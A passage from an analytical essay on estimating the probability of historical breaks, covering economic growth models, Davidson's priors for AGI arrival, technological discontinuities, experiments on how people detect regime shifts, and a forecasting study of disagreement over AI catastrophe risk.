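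Hanson gave no probability for any of this, and he became more cautious as he revised the paper. In May 2000 he wrote that, if the pattern held, the world economy "will likely see a very dramatic change within the next century". By December, he had softened this to "weakly suggests".

Two transitions are a very small sample. The model also placed the world in the middle of a slow transition to a 6.3-year doubling time, so growth should have been speeding up, but it slowed. Output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and the doubling from 2000 to 2019 took 19 years.

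A rival approach does without modes. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single equation with random shocks to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BC. He was then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Without the shocks and a small correction for depreciation, the equation is:

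**growth rate = *s* × (output)^*B***

Growth is exponential if *B* is zero, but if *B* is positive, a larger economy grows faster, for instance because more people have more ideas and everyone can use them. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55. At that value, each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. After the 19-year doubling that ended in 2019, the next ones would take 13, 9, 6 years and so on, and all would be over by about 2060. Roodman's fitted model predicts faster growth than recent decades have shown, and its median date for this "explosion" is 2047.

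Roodman does not believe output will become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that growth is unstable and could either rise enormously, most plausibly through AI, or collapse.

If growth accelerated smoothly, there are no separate breaks to count, and the continuity hypothesis itself predicts an explosion. The steady growth of recent decades is then the departure from the old pattern. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find instead that productivity rises by constant amounts, not constant percentages, so its growth rate falls as its level rises. Their Bayesian comparison favours additive growth even when they give it a low prior probability. A forecaster who expects the old regime to continue can therefore predict an explosion, steady growth or a slowdown, depending on which model they think describes that regime.

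Roodman tested whether history was smooth and described the result in a summary for Open Philanthropy. He fitted the model to the data up to 1700 and simulated many possible paths from there. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. He repeated the exercise for later dates, and output in 1870 and 1913 also came out above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, the chance of three given results in a row all being that high would be about one in a thousand. The four results since 1990 were all low. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

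He went further in an online discussion of Ben Garfinkel's paper *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. He granted that growth may accelerate in episodes, but gave "significant weight" to the possibility that all such episodes are over. Garfinkel's main objection was that most early population figures are guesses. Using figures up to 1700, he could not rule out that population had grown exponentially, with no acceleration in its growth rate.

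Another participant replied that the guesses would have to be wildly wrong for that. If output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700 and had always grown at that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold over the preceding 10,000 years. In Roodman's series, output grew only about 460-fold from 10,000 BC to 1820. This is good evidence that growth sped up, but it does not show whether the change was smooth or in steps. The same participant suggested using the base rate of past accelerations, which would mean a significant chance of another one with each doubling of output.

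None of this links the next acceleration to AI, but Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, gave a reason to make that link in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*. Many models that economists built to explain steady modern growth predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers, because more capital then produces more output, which can be invested in more capital. Davidson thought both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible.

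### A first success after many failures

Davidson derived a probability more directly in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. He imagined a forecaster who knows only how much effort has gone into AI since the field began in 1956, and that this effort had not produced AGI by the end of 2020. The forecaster treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success.

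The simplest version is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every annual chance of success from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 64 years without AGI, it gives a probability of 1/66 for the next year and 20% for the 16 years to 2036. But the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, which is far too high for an ambitious project.

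Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, 1/*N*. The update works like the one for an unknown hazard in the previous section, with a beta prior that counts as one earlier success in *N* trials. After *n* failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*N* + *n*), and over several trials it is:

**chance of success in the next *m* trials = *m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)**

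Statisticians call the resulting distribution of waiting times beta-geometric. With Davidson's central value of *N* = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%.

The answer depends mostly on *N*, and the record of failures is weak evidence about its value. Davidson's preferred range for the first-trial probability runs from 1/1000 to 1/100. Sixty-four failures in a row have a probability of 94% at the low end of that range and 61% at the high end, a Bayes factor of only 1.5. The forecast probability of AGI by 2036 still differs about sixfold, from 1.5% at the low end to 9% at the high end. Davidson points out that anyone who puts this probability well below 5% must have expected, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

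Davidson chose the range by looking at reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 examples of such technologies, with a median completion time of 75 years. A value of 1/300 implies a 25% chance of success within a century of effort. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and thinks others could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

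A trial can be a year, or it can be a fixed percentage increase in the total amount of research done on AI or in the computing power used to build the largest systems. The choice matters when effort grows faster than before. Suppose computing power doubled every two years from 1956 to 2020 and every year after that. The period from 2020 to 2036 is a quarter as long as the earlier period but contains half as many doublings. The table shows how Davidson's estimates for 2036 change with the choice of trial.

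| Trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

To combine them, he set initial weights by intuition, giving 30% to each kind of trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, then updated these weights on the failures to date. His central estimates were 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%), 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

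The start date raises the same difficulty as the thousand years without asphalt in the paving example. If the count began 10,000 years ago with *N* = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 4% to about 0.16%. Starting in 1956 assumes that earlier failures provide almost no evidence, because nobody was seriously trying. That assumption seems right for AGI, and the start date matters much less when trials are measured by effort, since nearly all the effort is recent.

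The method's most serious limitation is that it ignores how close AI systems are to AGI and how fast they are improving, which Davidson acknowledges is the most important evidence for some people. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were far less capable than AGI. The method also ignores the capabilities AI systems have gained since, which would probably raise the estimate. The 8%, 13% and 20% are best treated as a starting point from 2021, to which a forecaster still has to add the evidence about AI itself.

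### How much evidence should a forecast need?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, used Davidson's figures in this way. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he considers the reaction that a radical forecast is "too wild" to accept without extraordinary evidence. He treats this as a claim about priors and asks which simple ways of counting make the forecast look improbable, and by how much.

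Karnofsky gave AI that can automate the work needed to speed up science and technology more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. AGI would have this capability. If Davidson's 20% by 2100 is the prior, reaching two thirds takes a Bayes factor of 8. Reaching 50% by 2060 from a prior of 13% takes a factor of about 7. Two floods in the river town would supply more evidence than that, so Karnofsky's claim that the burden of proof is not enormous is reasonable.

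Another way of counting requires much stronger evidence. Karnofsky also gave a 15% to 30% chance that this century is the most important one in history, meaning that it decides what civilisation becomes. Depending on what counts as human, people have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is as long as the past, a century picked at random has a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 of being the most important. Raising that to 15% takes a Bayes factor of about 180 to 18,000.

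Karnofsky replies that this century is not a random pick. The economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history, and people have been trying to build AI for less than a century. He also thinks there could be a 10% chance that a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation begins within the next 100 centuries, which by itself gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance. He concedes that this is still roughly a hundred times lower than his own figure.

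The equal-chances prior is probably too low, because rapid growth and the first computers would have stood out on any sensible list of special features drawn up in advance. They are therefore less open to the objection that almost any century has features that make it look special afterwards. How much too low the prior is depends on how strongly such features go together with lasting change, and we have only one history from which to learn that.

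### Sudden jumps in technology

A break could also be a jump in what a technology can do. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such jumps in the past. The researchers began with promising cases, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. They chose a measure for each, such as the cotton ginned per person per day, and estimated how fast it had been improving. They measured the size of a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the old rate.

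Grace (2020) examined 37 trends and found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. One was the steamship *Great Eastern*, which Grace estimates was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size. The estimate uses British warships as a proxy because no complete series exists for the largest ships.

The researchers picked cases that looked likely to contain a jump, so finding ten events in 37 trends does not imply a high base rate. AI Impacts thinks the true rate of large jumps is low. It deals separately with first rises from zero, because any such rise is infinitely large compared with past progress. Someone who sees general intelligence as something a machine either has or lacks may therefore think the study excludes the most relevant cases.

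In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem. He took 50 technologies, from aviation to condoms, read about their histories and judged whether each contained a plausible jump and whether it was small, medium or big. Between 4 and 12 of the 50 (8% to 24%) had a big jump, depending on how strict he was. In technologies that ever showed a jump, the chance was roughly 1% a year.

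Sempere's sample is broader, but his definition is looser. Eight of his technologies overlapped with cases AI Impacts studied. He marked seven of them as plausibly big jumps, but only three of the eight contained a jump when measured against past trends.

Sempere later brought his figures into a debate among AI researchers, *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, where others had been using a rate of about 5%. A defender of gradual progress accepted 24% as the chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history, but argued that the chance of one just as AI reaches human level must be much lower. Sempere's figures support this, since a 24% chance that a technology is prone to big jumps, combined with a 1% chance of one each year if it is, gives only about a 2% chance of a jump in any particular decade.

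The defender also argued that researchers in large, well-funded fields have usually found the easy improvements already, which leaves less room for surprises. Of the big jumps, he accepted nuclear weapons and probably the printing press, but thought petroleum showed only a rapid rise in use. Another participant doubted that the modern transistor was a jump, because the cost of computation had been falling at almost the same rate before and after its invention in 1959.

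A critic of such comparisons objected to judging jumps by curves at all, because progress in shipbuilding may look smooth on a chart but did not look smooth to the Aztecs when European ships arrived. On this view, a jump is a change that comes faster than the people affected can respond. That definition fits the question of catastrophe better, but jumps defined this way are much harder to count, because an invention that is gradual for its makers can be sudden for everyone else.

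### Years or doublings

Hanson lists two past breaks, the transitions to farming and to industry. A forecaster who uses them to estimate the probability of another break by 2100 will get very different answers depending on whether they count time in years or in doublings of world output.

If the record begins two million years ago and contains two breaks, the hazard is one in a million per year. The probability of a break in the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 is then about 0.007%.

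The hazard can instead be measured per doubling of output. Hanson estimates that about 10,000 people were alive two million years ago, and Roodman's series begins with 4 million in 10,000 BC. Both populations lived at subsistence level, so output grew in proportion to population and doubled 8.6 times between those dates. It doubled another 15.5 times by 2019. Two breaks in 24 doublings give a hazard of 8.3% per doubling. If output keeps doubling every 19 years, 3.9 doublings remain before 2100, and the probability of a break is 29%.

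The table repeats both calculations for a record that begins in 10,000 BC, when the data become somewhat less speculative.

| Start of the record | Counting years | Counting doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million years ago | 0.007% | 29% |
| 10,000 BC | 1.2% | 42% |

For the longer record, counting time in doublings instead of years gives a probability about 4,000 times as high. That probability is also far less sensitive to the start date, because the long hunting era contains almost all of the years but only about a third of the doublings.

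Hanson gives a reason to measure the time between breaks in doublings of output rather than in years. A new way of producing things may need an economy of a certain size, or the number of chances to discover one may grow with the economy. In either case, the timing of breaks would depend on output. If the cause were something like an asteroid, years would be the better unit.

The historical record offers some evidence against a constant hazard per calendar year. Hunting lasted about 300 times as many years as farming, and a constant yearly hazard would produce a gap that large between two regimes in less than 1% of cases. Measured in doublings, hunting lasted 8.9 and farming 7.6, which is an unremarkable difference. However, someone who had already noticed this pattern could have chosen to count in doublings because it fits, and the early population figures are rough.

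The forecast still depends on the prior under the doubling clock, because two breaks are too few to estimate the hazard precisely. With the Beta(1, 9) prior from the previous section, two breaks in 24 doublings give a hazard of 8.8% per doubling, or about 30% by 2100. With Beta(1, 999), they give 0.3% per doubling, or about 1% by 2100. The forecast also depends on future growth. If the economy grew by only 2.5% a year, there would be fewer doublings by 2100, and the 29% in the table would fall to 20%.

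### Breaks in growth and breaks in risk

All these figures concern growth or capability, and a break in either need not change the rate of catastrophe. The *Great Eastern* was centuries ahead of its time, but the boiler explosion on its maiden voyage killed six people, far fewer than a global catastrophe would. Farming and industry transformed the economy without destroying civilisation. Nuclear weapons created a new way to destroy it without any visible jump in world growth. To turn one of these figures into a break probability for catastrophe, a forecaster must multiply it by the chance that such a break would change the risk. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 10% chance of changing the risk when it does, the relevant break probability is 2%. If it has a 50% chance of changing the risk, the break probability is 10%. Karnofsky gives at least a 50% chance that, soon after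 transformative AI arrives, humans will no longer be the main force in world events. His estimate is a judgement rather than a count of past cases, and it includes futures run by digital people, which need not be catastrophes.

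## How well do people judge the chance of a break?

Nobody can yet score a judgement like Karnofsky's, because it concerns a future break. But psychologists can create artificial breaks at a hazard rate they choose, work out the right answer with Bayes' rule, and compare people's judgements with it.

### Two urns and a possible switch

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, had 40 people at the University of Chicago watch a computer draw coloured balls from one of two urns. Each sequence of ten draws started with an urn of mostly red balls. Before each draw, the computer might switch to an urn of mostly blue balls, and it never switched back. After each draw, people stated the probability that the switch had happened. More accurate answers earned more money, and at the end of each sequence people learned whether and when the switch had happened.

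The experiment varied the hazard of a switch (2%, 5%, 10% or 20% per draw) and the mixture of the two colours in the urns (60:40, 75:25 or 90:10). The second urn had the same mixture with the colours reversed, so a blue ball multiplied the odds of a switch by 1.5, 3 or 9. The screen showed both values throughout, so people had all the information they needed to calculate the right answer.

If the first ball is blue, the probability of a switch should be 3% in the most stable and noisy system (2% hazard, 60:40 urns) and 69% in the most unstable and precise one (20% hazard, 90:10 urns).

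People's answers differed much less between systems than they should have. Massey and Wu compared each change in a person's answer with the change that Bayes' rule required, starting from the person's previous answer. In the unstable, precise system, a blue ball should typically have raised the probability by 23.1 percentage points, but people raised it by 11.6. In the stable, noisy system, they raised it by 2.2 points instead of 5.6. People under-reacted in 11 of the 12 combinations.

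Massey and Wu attribute the pattern to what they call system neglect, in which people respond mainly to the signal and too little to the system that produced it. People therefore tend to over-react to noisy signals in stable systems and under-react to precise signals in unstable ones. This prediction is relative, so it still holds if people under-react everywhere, as long as they do so most where signals are precise and breaks are common.

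The raw changes are ambiguous evidence for this. The shortfall in percentage points was larger in the unstable, precise system, but the shortfall as a share of the required change was larger in the stable, noisy one. People made only 39% of the required change in the stable, noisy system, compared with 50% in the other.

Clearer support comes from a model that Massey and Wu fitted to the answers. It applies Bayes' rule to distorted inputs:

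**effective hazard = α × true hazard**

**effective weight of a ball = (true weight)^β**

A perfect Bayesian has α and β equal to one in every system. System neglect predicts that α will be lower when the true hazard is higher, and that β will be lower when each ball carries more information. All nine comparisons between fitted values went in the predicted direction. After a first blue ball, someone with the fitted values would put the probability of a switch at about 7% in the stable, noisy system, where the correct answer is 3%, and at about 38% in the unstable, precise one, where it is 69%.

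The idea extends earlier work by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky on how people weigh evidence. Suppose a coin lands on one side 70% of the time, and someone has to work out which side. Getting 4 heads in 5 flips favours heads by about 13 to 1, while 32 heads in 60 flips favours heads by about 30 to 1, because only the difference between the numbers of heads and tails matters. Yet people find the first result more convincing, because they notice the high proportion of heads and give too little weight to the number of flips.

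### Ruling out random error

Random mistakes could produce a similar pattern, because most will be too low when the right answer is close to 100% and too high when it is close to zero. Massey and Wu tested this explanation on 32 students, using sequences of six balls chosen to make the right answer nearly the same in different systems. For example, after three reds followed by three blues, the probability of a switch is about 41% if the hazard is 5% and the urns are 60:40. It is almost the same after red, red, blue, red, blue, red if the hazard is 15% and the urns are 80:20.

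People gave higher probabilities when a striking run of balls came from a weak system than when an unremarkable run came from a strong one. Slips alone should have produced similar errors in both cases. For 29 of the 32 students, most comparisons between systems went in the direction that system neglect predicts.

A third experiment paid 50 students nine cents each time they correctly predicted the colour of the next ball. They were right 64% of the time, and a perfect Bayesian would have been right 69% of the time. They also changed their predictions 42% more often than the Bayesian would have. Overall, then, they over-reacted, whereas the first experiment, which used similar urns but asked for probabilities, had found mostly under-reaction. Massey and Wu suggest that the form of the answer matters because someone who states a probability can adjust it a little, while someone who names a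 colour can only keep it or switch.

The best policy in this task is to predict blue once the blue urn is more likely than the red one. On average, people first predicted blue when the probability of the blue urn was 90% in the unstable, precise system and 11% in the stable, noisy one. These figures probably exaggerate the bias. In the unstable, precise system, with a 20% hazard and 90:10 urns, a single blue ball raises the probability for the next draw from about 20% to at least 75%, so even a perfect Bayesian would first predict blue when its probability was already well above 50%. In the stable, noisy system, 40% of the balls in the red urn are blue, and some people may have guessed blue occasionally without believing that a switch had happened.

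### Replication and the effect of experience

Wang, Wu and Wu (2026), in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, repeated the probability task with 30 people in a brain scanner. George Wu worked on both papers, so the replication is not fully independent, but it used new participants and a hazard as low as 1%. The table compares the numbers people saw with the effective values implied by the fitted models.

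| Number on the screen | Massey and Wu | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard of 1% | not tested | 3.7% |
| Hazard of 2% | 3.4% | not tested |
| Hazard of 5% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Hazard of 10% | 7.1% | 6.5% |
| Hazard of 20% | 10% | not tested |
| Ball multiplies odds by 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Ball multiplies odds by 3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Ball multiplies odds by 9 | 5.6 | 3.5 |

In both experiments, people responded to a tenfold difference in hazard as if it were two- or threefold at most. Wang and colleagues also found that people over-reacted in the most stable and noisy system, where people in the first experiment had still under-reacted.

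A second group of 30 did the same task with no switches and only had to judge which urn the balls came from. They also gave too little weight to the difference between 60:40 and 90:10 urns, so this part of system neglect applies to how people use evidence in general, not just to how they judge breaks.

Wang and colleagues also found that people who gave a higher estimate of one hazard than others in the group tended to do so for the other hazards too. The same held for the weight they gave a ball as evidence. But a person's errors about how often breaks happen did not predict how badly they misread the evidence for one.

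Practice helps somewhat. In the first urn experiment, system neglect was strongest in the first four of the 18 sequences, then levelled off without disappearing. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) found large improvements in some of the 12 environments it studied and almost none in others. How much people learned depended heavily on how consistent the feedback was.

Other experiments had more favourable results. In *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, 96 people tracked quantities that changed often, and their estimates correlated strongly with the best possible estimates (0.96 for magnitudes and 0.80 for probabilities). These results are compatible with system neglect, because a correlation measures whether the two sets of estimates rise and fall together, and it can be high even if people consistently adjust too little.

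### Predicting numbers that jump

In the urn experiments, people knew the hazard and had to use it. Another group of experiments asks people to predict numbers and infers from their predictions what hazard they seem to assume. Nassar, Wilson and colleagues (2010), in *An Approximately Bayesian Delta-Rule Model Explains the Dynamics of Belief Updating*, start from the problem that a surprising number should change a forecast more if the process has changed than if the number is merely noise. The size of the change can be written as a "delta rule":

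**new prediction = old prediction + learning rate × (latest number − old prediction)**

The learning rate runs from zero, where the person ignores the latest number, to one, where the person repeats it. A good forecaster raises the rate when a break seems likely and lowers it as the new regime continues. Jepma, Murphy and colleagues (2016), in *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment*, found this pattern in a version of the task where people predicted where missiles would hit the earth. Participants' learning rates jumped immediately after a break and then fell over the following trials. Large errors also raised the rate more when the data were less noisy, as they should.

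People therefore adjust in the right direction, but they may still assume the wrong hazard. Wilson, Nassar and Gold examined this in *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* (2013), using data from 30 people who predicted numbers between 0 and 300. The numbers varied around an average with a standard deviation of 5 or 10, and at each break the average jumped to a random new value. The hazard was 0.1, except that no break could occur in the three trials after a break, so regimes lasted 13 trials on average.

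Wilson and colleagues fitted several models to the predictions, using the hazard that best matched each person. The models included the full Bayesian calculation, the simpler version by Nassar and colleagues, and mixtures of two or three delta rules with different fixed learning rates. In 2018 Wilson, Nassar and colleagues found that their code had used the wrong prior for change points, and they published new estimates in *Correction*.

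| Model | Average hazard, 2013 | Average hazard, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Nassar and colleagues' version | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Two delta rules | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Three delta rules | 0.12 | 0.44 |

The correction does not change the paper's main conclusion, that a mixture of a few delta rules describes people best, but it changes the assumed hazard considerably. In 2013 the best model had three delta rules and implied a hazard of 0.12, close to the true 0.1. After the correction, the best model has two and implies a hazard of 0.36, as if people expected regimes to last about three trials instead of 13.

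### How much people differ

People's estimated hazards vary widely around these averages. The standard error of each corrected average is 0.04, which for 30 people implies a standard deviation of about 0.22. In the best-fitting model, the assumed hazard ranges from about 0.14 at one standard deviation below the average to about 0.58 at one standard deviation above. Part of this spread is probably error in estimating each person's hazard, so the real differences may be smaller.

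Suppose these two people are confident that the current average is 100 and the standard deviation is 10, and they then see the number 125. If a new average could be anywhere from 40 to 260, 125 is about 2.6 times as likely after a break as without one. The first person should give a break a probability of 30%, and the second 78%. With the true hazard of 0.1, the probability is 22%. If the number had been 150, all three probabilities would be above 99.9%.

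A fitted hazard may not reflect what a person believes. When Wilson and colleagues used a single delta rule, the average learning rate was 0.88, so people nearly repeated the last number. A person might do this because it takes little memory, but the fitted hazard would still be high, as if they expected frequent breaks.

In *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* (Norton, Acerbi and colleagues, 2019), participants sorted tilted ellipses into two categories, and the probability of each category jumped without warning every 80 to 120 trials. Two models fitted the results about equally well. One was a Bayesian change-point model with mistaken beliefs about the task, including how long regimes last. The other was a running average of recent trials, pulled towards equal odds, which has no hazard rate. Norton and colleagues preferred the average because it is simpler.

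The hazard people assume can also depend on how they receive the evidence. *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures* compares two closely matched versions of a task in which a hidden state sometimes reverses. People behaved as if reversals were rarer when the evidence came as the outcome of their own actions than when it was a cue to the hidden state. A hazard fitted to a person in one task may therefore not describe the same person in another.

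### From the laboratory to a break in history

Massey and Wu give two business examples of the errors they study. In the late 1980s, Xerox moved resources into an X-ray method of making computer chips because it mistook Japanese interest in the method for a lasting shift in the industry. A decade earlier, the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed mountain bikes as a fad and lost its lead in the American market. These cases show that both errors can be expensive, but Massey and Wu chose them with hindsight and warn against reading much into them.

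The laboratory tasks are also far more repetitive than history. A block of 200 trials in the number task contains about 15 breaks, and participants see the correct number immediately after each prediction. Someone judging whether a unique historical break is coming gets no such practice. Experience would probably help less with historical breaks, because learning was found to depend on consistent feedback, though none of these experiments tested a single break without feedback.

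The table of effective hazards is not enough to correct real forecasts for people's tendency to overstate small hazards, because the lowest hazard tested was 1% per draw and the distortion changes with the task. When people stated probabilities, they treated a 10% hazard as about 7%. When they predicted colours, the fitted value was about 11.5%, although Massey and Wu caution against close comparisons because they fitted the two experiments differently. Neither result shows how people treat a hazard of one in 100,000, or one they haven't been told.

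We also cannot use system neglect to tell which side of a real dispute is wrong. Like Anna and Ben, an optimist and a pessimist can both update correctly on the same evidence and still end up far apart. The optimist then thinks the pessimist is over-reacting to noise in a stable system, while the pessimist thinks the optimist is ignoring a warning in an unstable one. An experimenter could say who was closer to the truth because the experimenter chose the hazard, but in a real dispute the hazard is part of what the two disagree about.

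Massey and Wu suggest that people's interests may also affect how quickly they recognise a change. A traditional retailer, for example, might be slower to notice a shift to online shopping than someone who would profit from it. Massey and Wu's experiments did not test this, since participants had no reason to prefer red or blue balls.

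## Does the disagreement over AI catastrophe come down to the break probability?

Optimists and pessimists about AI catastrophe could agree about everything except how likely a break is. The argument that this is their real disagreement runs as follows:

1. Both sides accept the same historical record, so they agree on the risk under continuity.
2. Both sides expect about the same risk if a break occurs.
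3. The evidence so far is about equally probable whether or not a break is coming, so neither side has moved far from its prior.
4. The gap between their forecasts therefore comes from their prior break probabilities.

The reasoning is valid because, in the two-regime formula, people who agree on both risks can differ only over the break probability. The premise about evidence is stronger than it needs to be, since people who agree on what the evidence means keep the same ratio between their odds, as Anna and Ben did. The argument could fail only if the two sides disagree about what the record implies, what a break would bring or what the evidence means.

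### What counts as a break

If "break" just means a rise in the rate of catastrophe, the claim that the disagreement comes down to the break probability is nearly true by definition. Someone who forecasts a 20% chance of catastrophe this century must think such a rise fairly likely, and someone who forecasts 0.1% must think it unlikely or small.

The claim that the disagreement comes down to the break probability is testable if a break is something that could happen without a catastrophe. It could be a break in economic growth, or a break in capability, where AI systems come to outperform people at most mental work. If an optimist and a pessimist give the same probability to a break in capability but very different probabilities to a catastrophe, the claim is false for that kind of break.

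### The adversarial collaboration

The best test of this question so far is an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree conduct a joint study, try to describe each other's views fairly, and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, and an article on it followed in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

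The researchers recruited 11 "sceptics" (optimists) and 11 "concerned" participants (pessimists). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and the other two were domain experts. All 11 had earlier given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to give a figure above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

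The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either world output below $1 trillion a year or a population below one million. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met members of the other group in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

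| Median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| At the end | 0.12% | 20% |

The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points but was still large in odds, where the ratio between the groups fell from about 330 to about 210. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the gap persists, because by the end each group could summarise the other's best arguments roughly as that group did itself.

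Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited growing government and public attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Their reason is about how well society would handle powerful AI, so it affects the risk after a break in capability more than the chance of a break.

Adversarial collaborations outside AI have also produced little convergence. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

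### Working out the break probabilities

Suppose the claim is right, and both groups put the risk of existential catastrophe at zero without a break and at 40% with one. The sceptics' 0.12% then implies a break probability of 0.3%, and the concerned group's 20% implies 50%. Replacing 40% with any other shared figure of at least 20% would change both break probabilities, but they would still differ by a factor of about 167, as the forecasts do.

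These implied figures don't match what the sceptics said about capability. Rosenberg and colleagues defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. If an existential catastrophe from AI requires powerful AI, the risk once it arrives is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. If the break is one in capability, its probability therefore explains none of the gap between the two groups' estimates of catastrophe.

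The groups disagreed about the probability of a break in growth. One group gave a 2% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, and the other gave 43%. They disagreed even more about what such growth would mean.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of growth above 15% by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Risk of existential catastrophe with such growth | 0.5% | 26% |
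| Risk without it | 0.1% | 20% |

If each group adopted the other's growth probability but kept its own risk estimates, the sceptics' forecast would rise from about 0.11% to 0.27%, and the concerned group's would fall from about 22% to 20%. Agreement about growth would therefore leave almost the whole gap between them.

All such calculations treat each group's medians as one person's views, but the median answers to two questions can come from different people. Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated the risks without growth from participants' other answers. The ratios are therefore approximate, though the results are too lopsided for this to matter much.

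### A limit on what the break probability can explain

The sceptics were much more worried about outcomes short of extinction. A survey near the end of the project asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, which also included a halving of the human population and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. Each column gives that group's median answers for different periods.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
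|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

Over the thousand years, the groups therefore gave bad outcomes total chances of 30% and 40%. (The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because it lists medians, which need not sum to 100%.) The sceptics' total is hard to reconcile with the idea that they expect the old regime to continue. They also expect the danger to be concentrated in the next two centuries, since 20% spread over the final eight is only about 2.4 percentage points per century.

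The figures for the years before 2100 limit the claim. If these outcomes can happen only after a break in risk, the sceptics must give such a break a probability of at least 7.6%, not 0.3%. The concerned group cannot go above 100%, so the two groups' break probabilities differ by a factor of at most 13. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe differ by a factor of 167, so their estimates of the risk given a break must differ by a factor of at least 13.

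This limit assumes that every bad outcome is a sign of a break. The sceptics gave a 4% chance to a large fall in well-being caused by human misuse of AI, which might happen without a new regime. Excluding that outcome would lower their minimum break probability to about 3.6%. The break probabilities could then differ by a factor of up to 28, and the risks given a break would still have to differ sixfold.

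### Arrival, speed and danger

Although the sceptics expect powerful AI this century, they expect little harm from it by 2100, partly because they think its effects will come slowly. Participants gave the year by which they expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force determining the future. The median was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, and three sceptics answered "never".

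The sceptics argued that even very capable AI would leave many important tasks that need people. They also expected robots to lag behind software, and thought societies might hold powerful AI back or find it too expensive to deploy. They gave a median probability of 20% that powerful AI is developed by 2100 but not widely used, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

We can use these dates to split the gap into arrival, speed and danger if we make some strong assumptions. A median year of 2450 suggests that a typical sceptic gives even odds to displacement within 427 years of the survey. If the hazard is constant, that implies a 12% chance of displacement by 2100, or 13% if powerful AI arrives. The same method gives 91% for the concerned group, slightly more than the 88% chance they give to powerful AI, so we assume in the table that they expect displacement whenever powerful AI arrives.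 We then set the danger figures so that the three factors multiply to each group's forecast.

| Step | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% | 1.0 |
| Speed: AI then displaces humans by 2100 | 13% | 100% | 7.7 |
| Danger: existential catastrophe follows | 1.0% | 23% | 22 |
| All three | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |

On a logarithmic scale, speed accounts for about 40% of the gap and danger for about 60%. This split is sensitive to the assumption of a constant hazard. If the sceptics think displacement is very unlikely before 2100 but more likely later, they might put its chance by 2100 at only 2%. Speed would then account for about three quarters of the gap. The break probability therefore explains a large part of the disagreement if the break is displacement, but not if it is the arrival of powerful AI.

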